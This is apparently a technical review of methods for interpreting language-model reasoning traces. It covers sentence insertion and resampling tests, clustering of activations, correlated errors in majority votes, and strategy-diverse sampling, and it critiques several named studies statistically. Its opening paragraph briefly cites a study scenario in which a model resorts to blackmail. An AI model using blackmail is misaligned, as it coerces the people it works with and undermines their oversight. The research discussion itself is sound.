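The test is most reliable when the model wrote the added sentences. In the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences, such as ones that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other traces barely changed the blackmail rate. Sentences that the model had sampled at the insertion point had larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. An unnatural edit can therefore make an influential idea look unimportant.

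This may not apply to maths. On MATH problems, the model carried on as if nothing had changed after 9% of handwritten sentences and 32% of resampled ones. Trying both kinds of sentence and checking whether the results agree is safest.

Sampling a natural sentence for a rare approach can take hundreds of continuations. If the model takes an approach in 1% of continuations from an opening, the experimenter needs about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If an approach never appears, the experimenter has to write the sentence.

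Models don't seem to notice most edits. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) warned four reasoning models that someone might have altered their traces, but the models detected alterations only slightly more often than chance. They found an irrelevant added step more easily, locating it in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases when told that there was one.

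Edits can also exaggerate the importance of a step, because a model may just follow the text it reads. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) tested this on chains of lookups. Rewriting a step changed the answer to the predicted one in 88.2% of cases. Replacing the model's internal activity at that step, without changing the text, did so in 76.9%.

The risk is greatest when the added sentence contains the answer. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid and interrupted its reasoning with a sentence stating that its second-choice move was correct. The model always switched its preference to the suggested move if its original preference was below 70%, and did so in 62.5% of cases if that preference was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move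 in only 9.6% of cases. In the seating problem, the added sentence should therefore mention numbered chairs but not 288, and a neutral sentence should serve as a control.

### Choices made before they appear in the text

A model may settle on an answer well before the answer appears in the trace. Okcu and colleagues stopped the reasoning at many points and forced the model to choose a move. In 99.87% of the 753 decisions where the trace contained a clearly stated choice, the model's preference had settled before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens.

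The choice may come even earlier. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could often predict whether a model would use a tool from its internal activity before it wrote any reasoning. Altering that activity reversed the decision in up to 79% of test cases, and the new reasoning often justified the reversed decision.

Being able to predict a model's answer from its internal activity doesn't by itself prove that the model decided early. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) applied a classifier to a model's internal activity just before the model named a wrong candidate. The classifier identified the candidate about to appear 97% of the time, but the final answer only 22% of the time, close to chance. In another model and task, the final answer was easier to predict than the next candidate, so the result depends on the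 setting.

The forced-branch test can miss an early choice if the cut comes too late. If the model has already settled on 288 before the cut, both branches may end with that answer, and the reading will seem irrelevant even if an earlier sentence about the chairs determined the answer. Repeating the test at earlier cuts would reveal this. But even a large effect shows only that the branch can change the answer, not why the model takes one branch more often than the other.

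Some influences on the answer build up over many sentences. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion. They picked 40 traces that followed the hint without mentioning it, and copied longer and longer openings of each into a prompt without the hint. The share of continuations giving the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. Forcing a branch at any one sentence would have shown little effect, although the text as a whole clearly affected the answer.

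## Clusters in a model's activations instead of its text

A trace can describe steps that had little influence on the answer, so some researchers cluster a model's activations instead of its text. Activations are the numbers each layer computes as the model processes a text. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, 2026) compares activations across thousands of maths solutions and concludes that the activations group by approach more than by subject.

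### Turning a solution into a signature

Goudarzi and colleagues drew 3,800 problems from five collections: GSM8K, MATH, MathQA (more word problems), NuminaMath (mostly competition problems) and DeepMind Mathematics (problems generated from templates). Each of eight open models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, answered every problem once using greedy decoding, giving 30,400 traces.

The researchers then replayed each trace. They fed the problem and the finished solution back through the same model in a single pass, and recorded activations only for the reasoning, leaving out the problem and everything from the final answer onwards. For each module (a component of the network), they computed three numbers:

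- the average absolute size of its activations, a
- their root-mean-square size, which gives more weight to large values
- an importance score, a × (size of the gradient / size of the module's weights)

The gradient measures how much small changes to the module's weights would change the probability the model assigns to its own solution. Suppose the solution has two tokens, and the module's activations are (1, −3) for the first and (2, −2) for the second. Their average absolute size is 2 and their root-mean-square size is 2.12. If the gradient is 0.02 times the size of the weights, the importance score is 0.04.

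The signature of a trace is the list of these numbers for all modules. It records how strongly each module activated on average over the whole solution, but not what activated it or when. In the example, changing the signs of the activations or swapping the two tokens would leave the first two numbers the same. Two traces on the seating problem, one with numbered chairs and one without, could therefore have nearly identical signatures even if the model represented the chairs differently.

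Finally, the researchers scaled each signature to length 1, reduced it to 20 numbers, scaled it again and applied k-means, using the silhouette score to choose a number of clusters from 5 to 12. They did this separately for each of the 40 combinations of model and collection, and found 225 clusters in total.

### Better than random partitions

The silhouette score averaged 0.204 and ranged from 0.123 to 0.323. For each combination, Goudarzi and colleagues also divided the same traces at random into groups of the same sizes as the clusters, 200 times. The real clusters scored higher than all 200 random groupings in every combination, which gives p = 1/201 for each.

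This is a weak test because a random partition ignores where the points are. Even the evenly spread points in the satisfiability section would pass it, since randomly splitting them in half would score about 0.

The choice of k also gives little evidence of natural groups. On MATH, all eight models ended up with five clusters, the smallest number allowed, so a smaller number might have scored higher.

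### What the judges compared

Two language-model judges, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, then read the five traces nearest each cluster's centre and tried to name a specific approach that at least four of the five followed. Generic labels such as "algebraic manipulation" didn't count, nor did labels that only repeated the subject area. As controls, the judges also read sets of five traces drawn at random from other clusters of the same model and collection.

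| Judge | Clusters with a shared approach | Controls with a shared approach |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 185 of 225 (82%) | 5 of 80 (6%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 174 of 225 (77%) | 9 of 80 (11%) |

This large gap is good evidence that traces with very similar signatures tend to have something in common that a judge can name, but it is weaker evidence about the clusters. The judges saw under 4% of the average cluster's 135 traces, and those were the most typical ones. The controls were random picks, which would look less alike than near neighbours even if the data had no clusters. A fairer control would be a randomly chosen trace and its four nearest neighbours, regardless of cluster boundaries. Showing judges five random members of each cluster would test whether the shared approach extends beyond the centre.

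Some of the labels are also very broad. In one MATH cluster, the five central problems come from precalculus, geometry, algebra and number theory. Their shared approach is labeled as turning the conditions into equations, eliminating variables and solving what remains. This label fits the problem with x + sin y = 2008 and x + 2008 cos y = 2007, where subtracting one equation from the other removes x. It fits another of the five much less well. In that problem, the task is to find the smallest n for which the reciprocals of all the nonzero digits in the numbers from 1 to 10ⁿ add up to a whole number. The solution counts how often each digit occurs and then checks divisibility.

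Any description broad enough to cover both solutions would also cover much of competition maths. These solutions use different tools and set-ups by the criteria Lee and colleagues gave their annotators. So "approach" here is a much coarser category than one that would distinguish treating Ann and Ben as a single unit from counting all seatings and subtracting those that keep them apart.

### Words follow the subject more than activations do

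Goudarzi and colleagues call a cluster topic-pure if more than 70% of its traces come from one subject area, as labelled by the collection.

| Collection | Subject areas | Activation clusters | Topic-pure clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1 | 43 | 43 (100%) |
| DeepMind Mathematics | 5 | 54 | 28 (52%) |
| MathQA | 2 | 42 | 11 (26%) |
| NuminaMath | 5 | 46 | 1 (2%) |
| MATH | 6 | 40 | 0 (0%) |
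| All | 19 | 225 | 83 (36.9%) |

When they clustered the same traces by word frequencies, 81.8% of the clusters were topic-pure. The adjusted Rand index between clusters and subject areas was 0.38 for the text and 0.10 for the activations.

GSM8K inflates both percentages because it has only one subject area, which makes all its clusters topic-pure by definition. Without it, the figure for activations falls to 22%. The figure for text would fall to about 77% if GSM8K supplied a similar number of text clusters, so the difference would still be large. The signatures evidently lose much of the vocabulary that ties a solution to its subject, which might be expected because they keep only the strength of each module's response.

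But clusters that don't follow the subject don't necessarily follow the approach. Goudarzi and colleagues report the judges' verdicts only for the activation clusters. If the judges had also found a shared approach in 80% of the text clusters, there would be no reason to prefer activations for finding approaches. There is also no figure for approach comparable to the 0.10 for subject areas, because that figure uses all 30,400 traces and the judges saw only 1,125 of them.

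Trace length is another possible explanation. The gradient comes from an average over tokens and tends to be smaller for long traces because the tokens' contributions partly cancel. Traces of similar length may also come from problems of similar difficulty, and often from similar kinds of calculation. Goudarzi and colleagues don't control for length, although they could easily cluster the traces by length alone and show those clusters to the same judges.

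They also don't replay the traces through an untrained network. Such a network has learned nothing about maths, but its activations still depend on the text. If its clusters looked just as coherent, the coherence would come from the text and not from how the trained models process it.

### Requested approaches and paraphrases

The third test changes the approach while keeping the problem the same. For each of 50 problems, Goudarzi and colleagues wrote one baseline prompt, two paraphrases of it, and several prompts that each requested a different valid approach (130 of these in total). They had each model solve all 280 versions, then clustered the new signatures.

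The shift rate is the share of problems whose approach prompts fell into at least two clusters. Paraphrase invariance is the share of paraphrases that stayed in the same cluster as the baseline. Seven of the eight models passed, which required a shift rate of at least 50% and a paraphrase invariance of at least 70%.

The two rates can't be compared directly, because one is measured on groups of prompts and the other on single prompts. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, 72% of paraphrases stayed in the baseline's cluster. If the approach prompts were just as likely to stay, and moved independently, two of them would both stay with probability 0.72² = 0.52, so they could land in different clusters at most 48% of the time. With three prompts, the limit is 1 − 0.72³, or 63%. These are upper limits because prompts that leave the baseline's cluster may all move to the same new one.

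| Model | Paraphrases that stayed | Limit with two prompts | Limit with three prompts | Observed shift rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% | 48% | 63% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 29% | 41% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78% | 39% | 53% | 60% |
| Ministral-8B | 82% | 33% | 45% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | 77% | 89% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% | 42% | 56% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 70% | 51% | 66% | 84% |
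| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 72% | 48% | 63% | 78% |

A shift rate of 64% is therefore strong evidence for Qwen2.5-7B and very weak evidence for Qwen2.5-1.5B. With 50 problems, the standard error of such a rate is about seven percentage points. Still, all eight models exceed the limit for three prompts, including Mistral-7B, which failed the official test because its signatures are sensitive to wording. So asking for another approach probably moves the signature more than a paraphrase does. Goudarzi and colleagues could check this directly by comparing the share of approach prompts that left the baseline's cluster with the share of paraphrases that did.

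It is less clear what the movement means. The shift rate counts the approach the prompt requested, whether or not the model used it. A request to list all cases may produce a much longer solution than a request to use a formula, so length could explain this result too. The clusters in this test were newly fitted to the 280 prompts, so the result doesn't validate the clusters the judges labelled.

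The shift rate also measures only whether signatures change cluster, not which cluster they join. If the clusters represent approaches, solutions that list cases should end up in the same cluster even when they solve different problems. But the shift rate would also be high if signatures moved to an arbitrary cluster whenever the request changed.

### From one run per problem to many

Each model solved each of the 3,800 problems only once, so the clusters group problems that produce similar activations. They can't explain why twenty runs on the seating problem split 12–8 between two answers. Length, difficulty and subject also vary across problems, along with the approach. Repeated runs on one problem would remove the differences that come from the problem itself.

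Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) come closer to this in *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs*. They sampled 512 solutions from Qwen3-8B for each of 204 problems in the Game of 24, where the task is to combine four numbers to make 24. Each problem has at least four kinds of solution. For 2, 6, 10 and 12, one kind is (12 − 10) × 6 × 2 and another is (10 − 6) × 12 / 2.

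They compared text embeddings with hidden states, the activations that one layer passes to the next. For each, they measured how often two solutions of the same kind were more similar than two solutions of different kinds. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Part of the response compared | Text embeddings | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Final answer only | 0.95 | 0.92 |

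The scores for the final answer are high almost by definition, because the final expression determines the kind of solution. Hidden states averaged over the whole response barely beat guessing and did no better than the text. This is discouraging for Goudarzi and colleagues' signatures, which are also averaged over the whole solution. However, a model playing this game probably tries combinations until one works. If so, most traces share an approach and differ only in which combination worked, so a good measure of approach should not separate them.

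Repeated sampling doesn't remove surface variation either. In *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) sampled 500 answers from Qwen3-8B to each of 300 ambiguous questions. They represented each answer with a text embedding and an attribution vector, which estimates how much each learned feature in the prompt contributed to the answer's words. A grouping that was clean in the embeddings could be poor in the attribution vectors, and vice versa, so they clustered on both together.

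One question was who sang "If God was one of us". The three coarsest clusters differed in style, such as whether the song title was in bold and whether the answer went on to describe a band. The artists named varied widely within each cluster, so the clusters did little to explain the disagreement about the singer.

To be convincing, the experiment on the seating problem would need several hundred sampled traces, and each replay would have to stop before the first candidate answer so that the answer can't shape the clusters. The clusters would have to score higher than those k-means finds in simulated data without groups. They would also have to match people's labels for each trace's approach better than clusters based on length or vocabulary do.

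Even then, the clusters might only repeat what a reader could learn from the text. To show that activations add something, the clusters would have to account for disagreement that remains once the approach is known:

I(answer; cluster | approach)

This is the mutual information between cluster and answer among traces with the same approach label, averaged over approaches. If it is no higher than the value from cluster labels shuffled within each approach, the activations explain nothing about the answer beyond what the approach labels explain. The same model computes the same activations whenever it processes the same text, so replaying can't separate two runs with identical traces. It can only add differences in the text that a reader missed or considered unimportant.

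### Grouping steps by their hidden states

Other studies cluster single steps, which avoids averaging over a whole solution but can introduce a different problem. In *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) sorted steps from three small models' traces into five clusters and gave them names by hand, such as "problem framing" and "answer synthesis". To support the names, they showed that the clusters tend to occur at different positions in a trace.

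That check isn't independent of the method. Each step's description comes from a matrix that sums products of hidden states over all the steps so far. If each token's hidden state were a single number, the matrix would be a running total of squares, which can never fall. The 64 largest eigenvalues, which Yu and colleagues take from the matrix, can't fall from one step to the next either. A late step's description therefore differs from an early one's whatever the steps contain.

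For their Llama model, the average positions of the five clusters are almost the same on three very different sets of questions:

| Questions | Average position of each cluster's steps, earliest cluster first |
|---|---|
| Social situations (SocialIQA) | 1.16, 1.58, 2.14, 3.09, 6.47 |
| Common sense (CSQA) | 1.18, 1.65, 2.07, 3.06, 6.46 |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 1.17, 1.56, 2.06, 3.15, 6.50 |

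The simpler explanation is that k-means has divided the running total into ranges. The alternative, which is conceivable, is that reasoning about a friend's plans passes through the same five stages at the same points as reasoning about the price of eggs. The hand-written names for SocialIQA also put "answer synthesis" third and "scenario description" fourth, which is an odd order for stages of reasoning.

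Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) reuse this way of describing steps in *How Hard Does It Think?*, with seven clusters. They found that hidden states change less from layer to layer in wrong traces than in correct ones, but only in some clusters, particularly late ones. They describe this link as a correlation, and because the clusters depend on position, it may reflect late steps in general rather than a particular kind of reasoning.

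*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* offers better evidence. The researchers averaged activations over each sentence separately. They then trained sparse autoencoders, networks that each had 5 to 15 categories and described each sentence using a few of them. When they retrained one autoencoder five times from different random starting points, an average of 93.3% of the categories matched between runs. The categories are therefore stable, but categories based on sentence length would be stable too.

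The researchers also tested whether the categories could be used to change what a model does. They took base models without reasoning training and learned one vector per category to add to the base model's activations. They used the corresponding reasoning model to determine when to add each vector. This closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model when the reasoning model was trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% when it was trained on another model's traces.

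The categories were of similar quality in both groups, judged by their consistency, completeness and distinctness, so good categories didn't guarantee that the associated vectors would have a large effect. The researchers had to learn the vectors separately because the autoencoder finds directions along which activations vary a lot, and those may not be the directions that affect behaviour. The categories also describe functions, such as checking a result, that can occur in any approach, so they wouldn't distinguish the two readings of the seating problem.

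### From clusters to representation

Even perfect separation can be misleading. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the hidden states of Qwen3-14B, and it recognised deductive, inductive and abductive questions with 100% accuracy. But each type of question came from a different dataset. Once they removed whatever the dataset, the number of answer options and the response length could predict, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

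This doesn't show that the model treats the three types alike, because each type had its own dataset, and removing the dataset's effect also removes any real difference between the types. The hidden states came from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so they couldn't reflect the steps it went on to write. This design therefore can't distinguish a type of reasoning from a type of question. Goudarzi and colleagues largely avoid this problem by clustering each collection separately, but similar problems within a collection can still produce similar signatures for reasons other than approach.

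Their results support the claim that the strength of a model's activations carries some information about how it solves a problem. The title makes a stronger claim, that the reasoning is organised by approach and not by topic. Testing that would require labelling every trace by approach and comparing how well approach, subject and length each account for the same clusters.

Testing whether the model uses the distinction requires changing the activations. Cho and colleagues strengthened or weakened the features most associated with a cluster and measured the model's preference for that cluster's answers. On the ambiguous questions, the correlation between the strength of the change and the preference was 0.20 to 0.35, depending on the settings, compared with close to zero for clusters based on text alone. This is some evidence that clustering activations can find features that influence the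 answer and that text clusters miss.

The effect was weaker for reasoning. In traces from the very small Qwen3-0.6B on maths problems, features from one step had an average correlation of only 0.13 with the preferred content of a later step. Most of this average came from the first step, whose features had a correlation of 0.64 with the second step and 0.27 with the twelfth. For most other pairs of steps, the correlation was close to zero.

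## Majority votes when many traces share an approach

A majority vote works best when errors are independent across traces, as slips usually are. If one trace on the seating problem miscalculates 4! as 20 and another forgets to double, they answer 40 and 24, and neither answer collects many votes. But traces that assume numbered chairs all reach 288 if they calculate carefully, so their votes add up. Sampling more traces makes slips less likely to sway the vote, but it doesn't change the share of traces that take the unintended reading.

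### How many votes eight traces are worth

Suppose each of N traces is right with probability p across a set of questions, and the correlation between any two traces being right is ρ. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the variance of the share of correct traces:

p(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

Independent traces would give p(1 − p)/N. The correlated traces therefore carry as much information as a smaller number of independent ones:

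effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Eight traces with ρ = 0.3 count as 8/3.1, or 2.6, votes. Sixty-four count as only 3.2, and the total can't exceed 1/ρ, or 3.3, however many traces are sampled. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) makes the same point about agents that share a bias: adding more of them doesn't by itself keep making the majority more reliable.

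Separately sampled traces are correlated across questions because a model is reliably right on some questions and reliably wrong on others, partly because its traces share an approach. On any one question, the traces are uncorrelated, since each is a fresh draw from the same distribution.

Suppose a model's usual approach is sound for three quarters of questions, where 80% of its traces are right, and faulty for the rest, where 20% are right. Overall, 65% of traces are right, and

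ρ = 0.75 × 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.2)² / (0.65 × 0.35) = 0.30

If the wrong traces on a question all give the same answer, a vote of eight traces is right on 73% of questions. A vote of eight independent traces with the same accuracy would be right on 80%. With hundreds of traces, the vote's accuracy rises only to 75%, but it would approach 100% if the traces were independent.

Measured correlations can be much higher. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 among three language-model calls that produced trading signals, which leaves 1.03 effective votes. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with an expected 64.9% for independent calls. Using different models doesn't necessarily help. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the same formula to nine LLM judges from seven model families and finds that they amount to two effective votes.

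The formula depends only on whether each trace is right, but the particular wrong answers also affect the vote. When most traces are wrong, the correct answer can still win if the wrong answers differ, but not if they are all the same.

### Wrong answers coincide more often with reasoning on

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) measured how often they coincide. The main comparison is between reasoning on and reasoning off in two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Each model has the same weights in both modes, so differences in training can't explain the results. With four other models, the study has 74,944 samples, eight from each model or mode on each of 1,171 problems.

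The collision index is the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem, picked at random, are the same. If n answers are wrong and nₐ of them are the particular answer a, then

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

For example, if five traces on the seating problem are wrong, four with 288 and one with 40, C is 12/20, or 0.6.

Reasoning makes the models more accurate, so the two modes fail on different problems. The fairest comparison uses only problems that each mode got wrong at least twice:

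| Problems | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| AIME | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.14 | 0.27 | too few | too few |
| GPQA-Diamond (four options) | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

The index rises in all nine comparisons, but these come from only two models, and none of the five on maths is statistically significant by itself. The evidence is therefore more in the consistent direction than in any single result. Althoubi also notes that reasoning cut the number of distinct answers on MATH-500 from 522 to 339 for the smaller model. This is weaker evidence, because a model that is right more often gives fewer different answers anyway.

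Reasoning could produce this rise without making faulty approaches more common. Suppose that, with reasoning off, 40 of 100 traces on the seating problem give 48, 30 give 288 and 30 make slips that all lead to different answers. The collision index is 0.25. If reasoning corrects 25 of the slips but doesn't change which reading of the question each trace uses, 30 of the 35 remaining wrong answers are 288, and the index is 0.73. The unintended reading is no more common than before, but it now accounts for most of the errors. Althoubi recorded only answers, not approaches, so the data can't show whether this happened. Clustering the wrong traces in each mode by approach would test it.

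Agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. In the earlier example, the model's usual approach is sound for three quarters of questions. If all eight traces agree, the answer is right 75% of the time, because the traces are just as likely to agree when the approach is faulty as when it is sound. If the traces were independent, with the same 65% accuracy, unanimous answers would be right 99% of the time. Agreement shows that the model follows an approach consistently, but we need another way to check whether the approach is sound.

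Real models usually do better than this invented one. With reasoning on, the smaller Qwen3 model's samples agreed more on a correct answer than on a wrong one in about 92% of comparisons on MATH-500 and 81% on the other benchmarks. With reasoning off, the figures were 95% and 87%. Most samples were wrong on 37% of problems without reasoning but on only 14% with it, so reasoning didn't make voting less useful overall.

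Weighting votes by the model's confidence didn't fix shared errors. Althoubi tried 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark, and none was significantly better than a plain majority vote after correction for multiple tests. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain vote in 98.5% of cases.

### Spreading the votes over several approaches

If traces with the same approach share errors, spreading a fixed number of votes over more approaches should help. Lee and colleagues tested this on their maths problems with at least three workable approaches. GPT-5.2 wrote a plan for each approach, and the researchers kept a plan only if the small model Qwen3-4B reached the right answer with it at least once in eight tries. Three other models then wrote solutions that followed the plans. The researchers drew sets of solutions covering one, two or four approaches, with equal numbers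 from each, so a solution was on average equally likely to be right however many approaches its set covered.

| Majority vote, % correct | 16 traces, one approach | 16 traces, two approaches | 16 traces, four approaches | 4 traces, four approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.1 | 62.9 | 64.9 | 56.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.0 | 51.4 | 57.4 | 45.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.2 | 69.6 | 71.6 | 66.0 |

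For Llama and GPT-4o-mini, four traces that each used a different approach did slightly better than sixteen that all used the same one, as the formula for effective votes predicts. When GPT-4o-mini wrote its own plans, going from one approach to four with sixteen traces gained only 2.4 points, compared with 6.4 points when GPT-5.2 wrote the plans.

To illustrate the gain with invented numbers, suppose a model is right 70% of the time with three approaches to a question and 10% of the time with a fourth. If all the traces use one randomly assigned approach, a large majority vote is right three times out of four. Spreading the traces evenly over all four approaches makes 55% of them right, so a large vote is almost always right. But if the model is right 70% of the time with only one approach and 10% with the others, 25% of the spread traces are right, and the correct answer loses the vote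 whenever the wrong answers coincide.

This experiment compares several assigned approaches with a single approach that the researchers also assigned. Without an assigned approach, a model would probably favour one it is good at, and might mix several. The experiment therefore shows that assigning several approaches beats assigning one, but not that it beats ordinary sampling.

### Mixed strategies in a maths competition

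*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) compared varied instructions with ordinary sampling in AIMO 3, a competition that gives a program five hours to solve 50 olympiad-level problems on one graphics processor. Nitarach's program ran gpt-oss-120b eight times per problem at temperature 1, let it use Python, and took a vote that gave confident attempts more weight. In some submissions, the program gave some attempts the standard instructions and told the others to start with small cases, work backwards, or classify the problem first.

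The last column below, which isn't from the study, gives the score each mix would get if it matched the average of its parts.

| Instructions for the eight attempts | Problems solved, out of 50 | Average of the parts |
|---|---|---|
| All standard (mean of 21 runs) | 39.3 | |
| All small cases | 37 | |
| All working backwards | 39 | |
| All classifying first | 36 | |
| 5 standard, 1 of each other | 40 | 38.6 |
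| 3 standard, 2 small cases, 2 backwards, 1 classifying | 40 | 38.2 |
| 2 of each | 38 | 37.8 |

The three mixes average 39.3, the same as the standard instructions, so mixing made no measurable difference. The scores don't support Nitarach's conclusion that more diversity means worse performance, because every row except the first is a single run and the standard runs had a standard deviation of 1.7 problems.

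The explanation offered is that a high temperature already makes the errors independent. It rests on estimates of the correlation between attempts, all 19 of which were negative. But the estimator takes the model's accuracy on a problem from the same votes whose correlation it measures. With v correct votes out of N, it reduces to

−1 / (N − 1)

for any v other than 0 or N. It gives −0.143 for eight attempts and −0.5 for three, whatever the model did. A valid estimate would have to compare attempts across problems.

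There is also some evidence that errors coincide. According to the competition's hosts, gpt-oss-120b solves about 45.5 of the problems at least once in 20 attempts, about six more than a vote gets right on average. Nitarach attributes the gap to correct answers losing to a more common wrong one, which can happen only if multiple attempts reach the same wrong answer.

### Whether the model can carry out the approach

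The two studies' results may differ because spreading votes across approaches helps only if the model can carry them out. Lee and colleagues screened their plans for this, while the competition used the same instructions for every problem. For example, "Start with small cases" is good advice for a counting problem but little use for many geometry problems.

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned one version of Qwen3-4B to write three solutions with different approaches, and another to write one approach in three different formats. On problems where the model could carry out the alternative approaches, the first version was 11.7 points more accurate than the second. On 30 problems whose alternatives worked for a stronger model but not for this one, the gain was 3.5 points, with a 95% interval that includes zero. The experiment didn't involve voting, and the second group of problems may differ in other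 ways. But the difference between the two gains is large compared with its uncertainty, so the ability to carry out an approach probably matters.

An inability to follow the alternative instructions doesn't explain much of the competition result. If the model couldn't follow them, it should have done badly when all eight attempts used them, but it still solved 36 to 39 problems.

The choice of baseline explains more. Lee and colleagues compared mixed sets with the average of single-approach sets, which is shown in the last column of the table. Against that baseline, the three competition mixes solved 1.4, 1.8 and 0.2 more problems. The average gain is 1.1 problems, or about 2 percentage points, and the standard error is about as large if every run varies as much as the standard ones. Lee and colleagues found gains of 5 to 11 points with eight votes. The competition result is compatible with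 the lower end of that range or with no gain. Mixing may have helped a little, but the weaker instructions may have cancelled the benefit.

It is also unclear how much the instructions changed the approach, because nobody clustered the competition traces. A model told to work backwards may have produced the same solution as in a standard attempt.

### Sampling every strategy equally

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Strategy-Selection Bias in Reasoning for More Effective Test-Time Scaling*, let the model propose strategies for each problem. They first drew 500 traces from GPT-4o-mini on each of several AIME problems and had OpenAI's o3 cluster them. The most common strategy always had more traces than all the others combined, often over twice as many. Their method, TTS-Uniform, counteracts this preference in four steps:

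1. Ask the model to list possible strategies for the problem without solving it. (A variant finds them by looking for chains of steps that recur in a few sample traces.)
2. Add each strategy to the question in turn and sample the same number of traces for each.
3. Compute the entropy of the answers within each strategy and drop the strategies with the highest entropy.
4. Take a majority vote over the remaining traces.

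In one set of tests, GPT-4o-mini used 16 strategies with four traces each. These are the results on AIME for the version that shows the model examples of strategy lists:

| Problems solved, out of 30 | Ordinary majority vote | TTS-Uniform |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, AIME 2024 (64 traces) | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, AIME 2025 (64 traces) | 1 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, AIME 2024 (32 traces) | 18 | 21 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, AIME 2025 (32 traces) | 17 | 21 |

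On AQuA, a set of easier algebra questions, the gains were only 0.8 and 1.6 points. The AIME gains are three to five problems each, a small sample, but they all go the same way. Assigned strategies beat ordinary sampling here, unlike in the competition. This may be because the strategies were written for the particular problem, or because the models were much weaker and had more room to improve.

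With GPT-4o-mini and 32 traces on AIME 2025, the first two steps, listing strategies and sampling them equally, raised the number of problems solved from 1 to 6. Dropping high-entropy strategies added one more. But equal sampling gives an approach extra votes if the model lists it twice under different names.

The entropy filter is the riskier part, because a consistently wrong approach has low entropy. Take three strategies for the seating problem, with four traces each:

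| Strategy | Answers | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Glue Ann and Ben together | 48, 48, 48, 40 | 0.81 |
| Subtract the seatings that keep them apart | 48, 48, 48, 50 | 0.81 |
| Number the chairs | 288, 288, 288, 288 | 0 |

Without the filter, 48 wins by six votes to four. If the filter drops one of the first two strategies for its high entropy, 288 wins by four votes to three. Small samples make this problem worse. A strategy that is right 80% of the time gives at least one wrong answer in 59% of samples of four traces. A strategy that always leads to the same wrong answer has zero entropy in every sample.

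Wu and colleagues justify the filter by arguing that longer strategies give more chances for error and therefore less stable answers. They support this with six algebra problems, on which strategies with lower entropy were generally more accurate. The argument is reasonable for slips, but a short strategy can also misread the question. Their theorem doesn't cover this case either. It shows that favouring strategies with low error rates lowers the average error rate, which doesn't help if the low-entropy strategies have high error rates.

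The filter reduces within-approach disagreement and leaves the vote to settle between-approach disagreement. The same traces could instead be used to examine the between-approach disagreement. Each trace had its strategy label before it had an answer, so a table of strategies against answers would meet both conditions for the decomposition. Four traces per strategy are too few for a reliable estimate, and a model may follow an assigned strategy differently from one it chose. But the table would still show that 288 comes only from traces with numbered chairs.

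### Clustering within each answer

Petullo, George and colleagues (2026), in *VecCISC*, instead use clusters to reduce the computation needed for a weighted vote. In the method they build on, a critic (a second call to a language model) reads every trace and rates its confidence in the answer from 0 to 1, and these ratings serve as the weights. VecCISC samples 20 traces, groups them by final answer, and clusters their embeddings within each group. The critic then reads only the trace nearest the centre of each cluster, which is meant to skip duplicates and outliers.

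Across five models and five question sets, this reduced critic calls by 35% with k-means and 30% with hierarchical clustering. With hierarchical clustering, average accuracy was 0.1 points higher than when the critic read everything and 0.7 points higher than with a plain majority vote. The reported 47% cut in total tokens can't be right, because the critic accounts for 77% of all tokens and its use fell by at most 36%, which makes the total saving about 28%.

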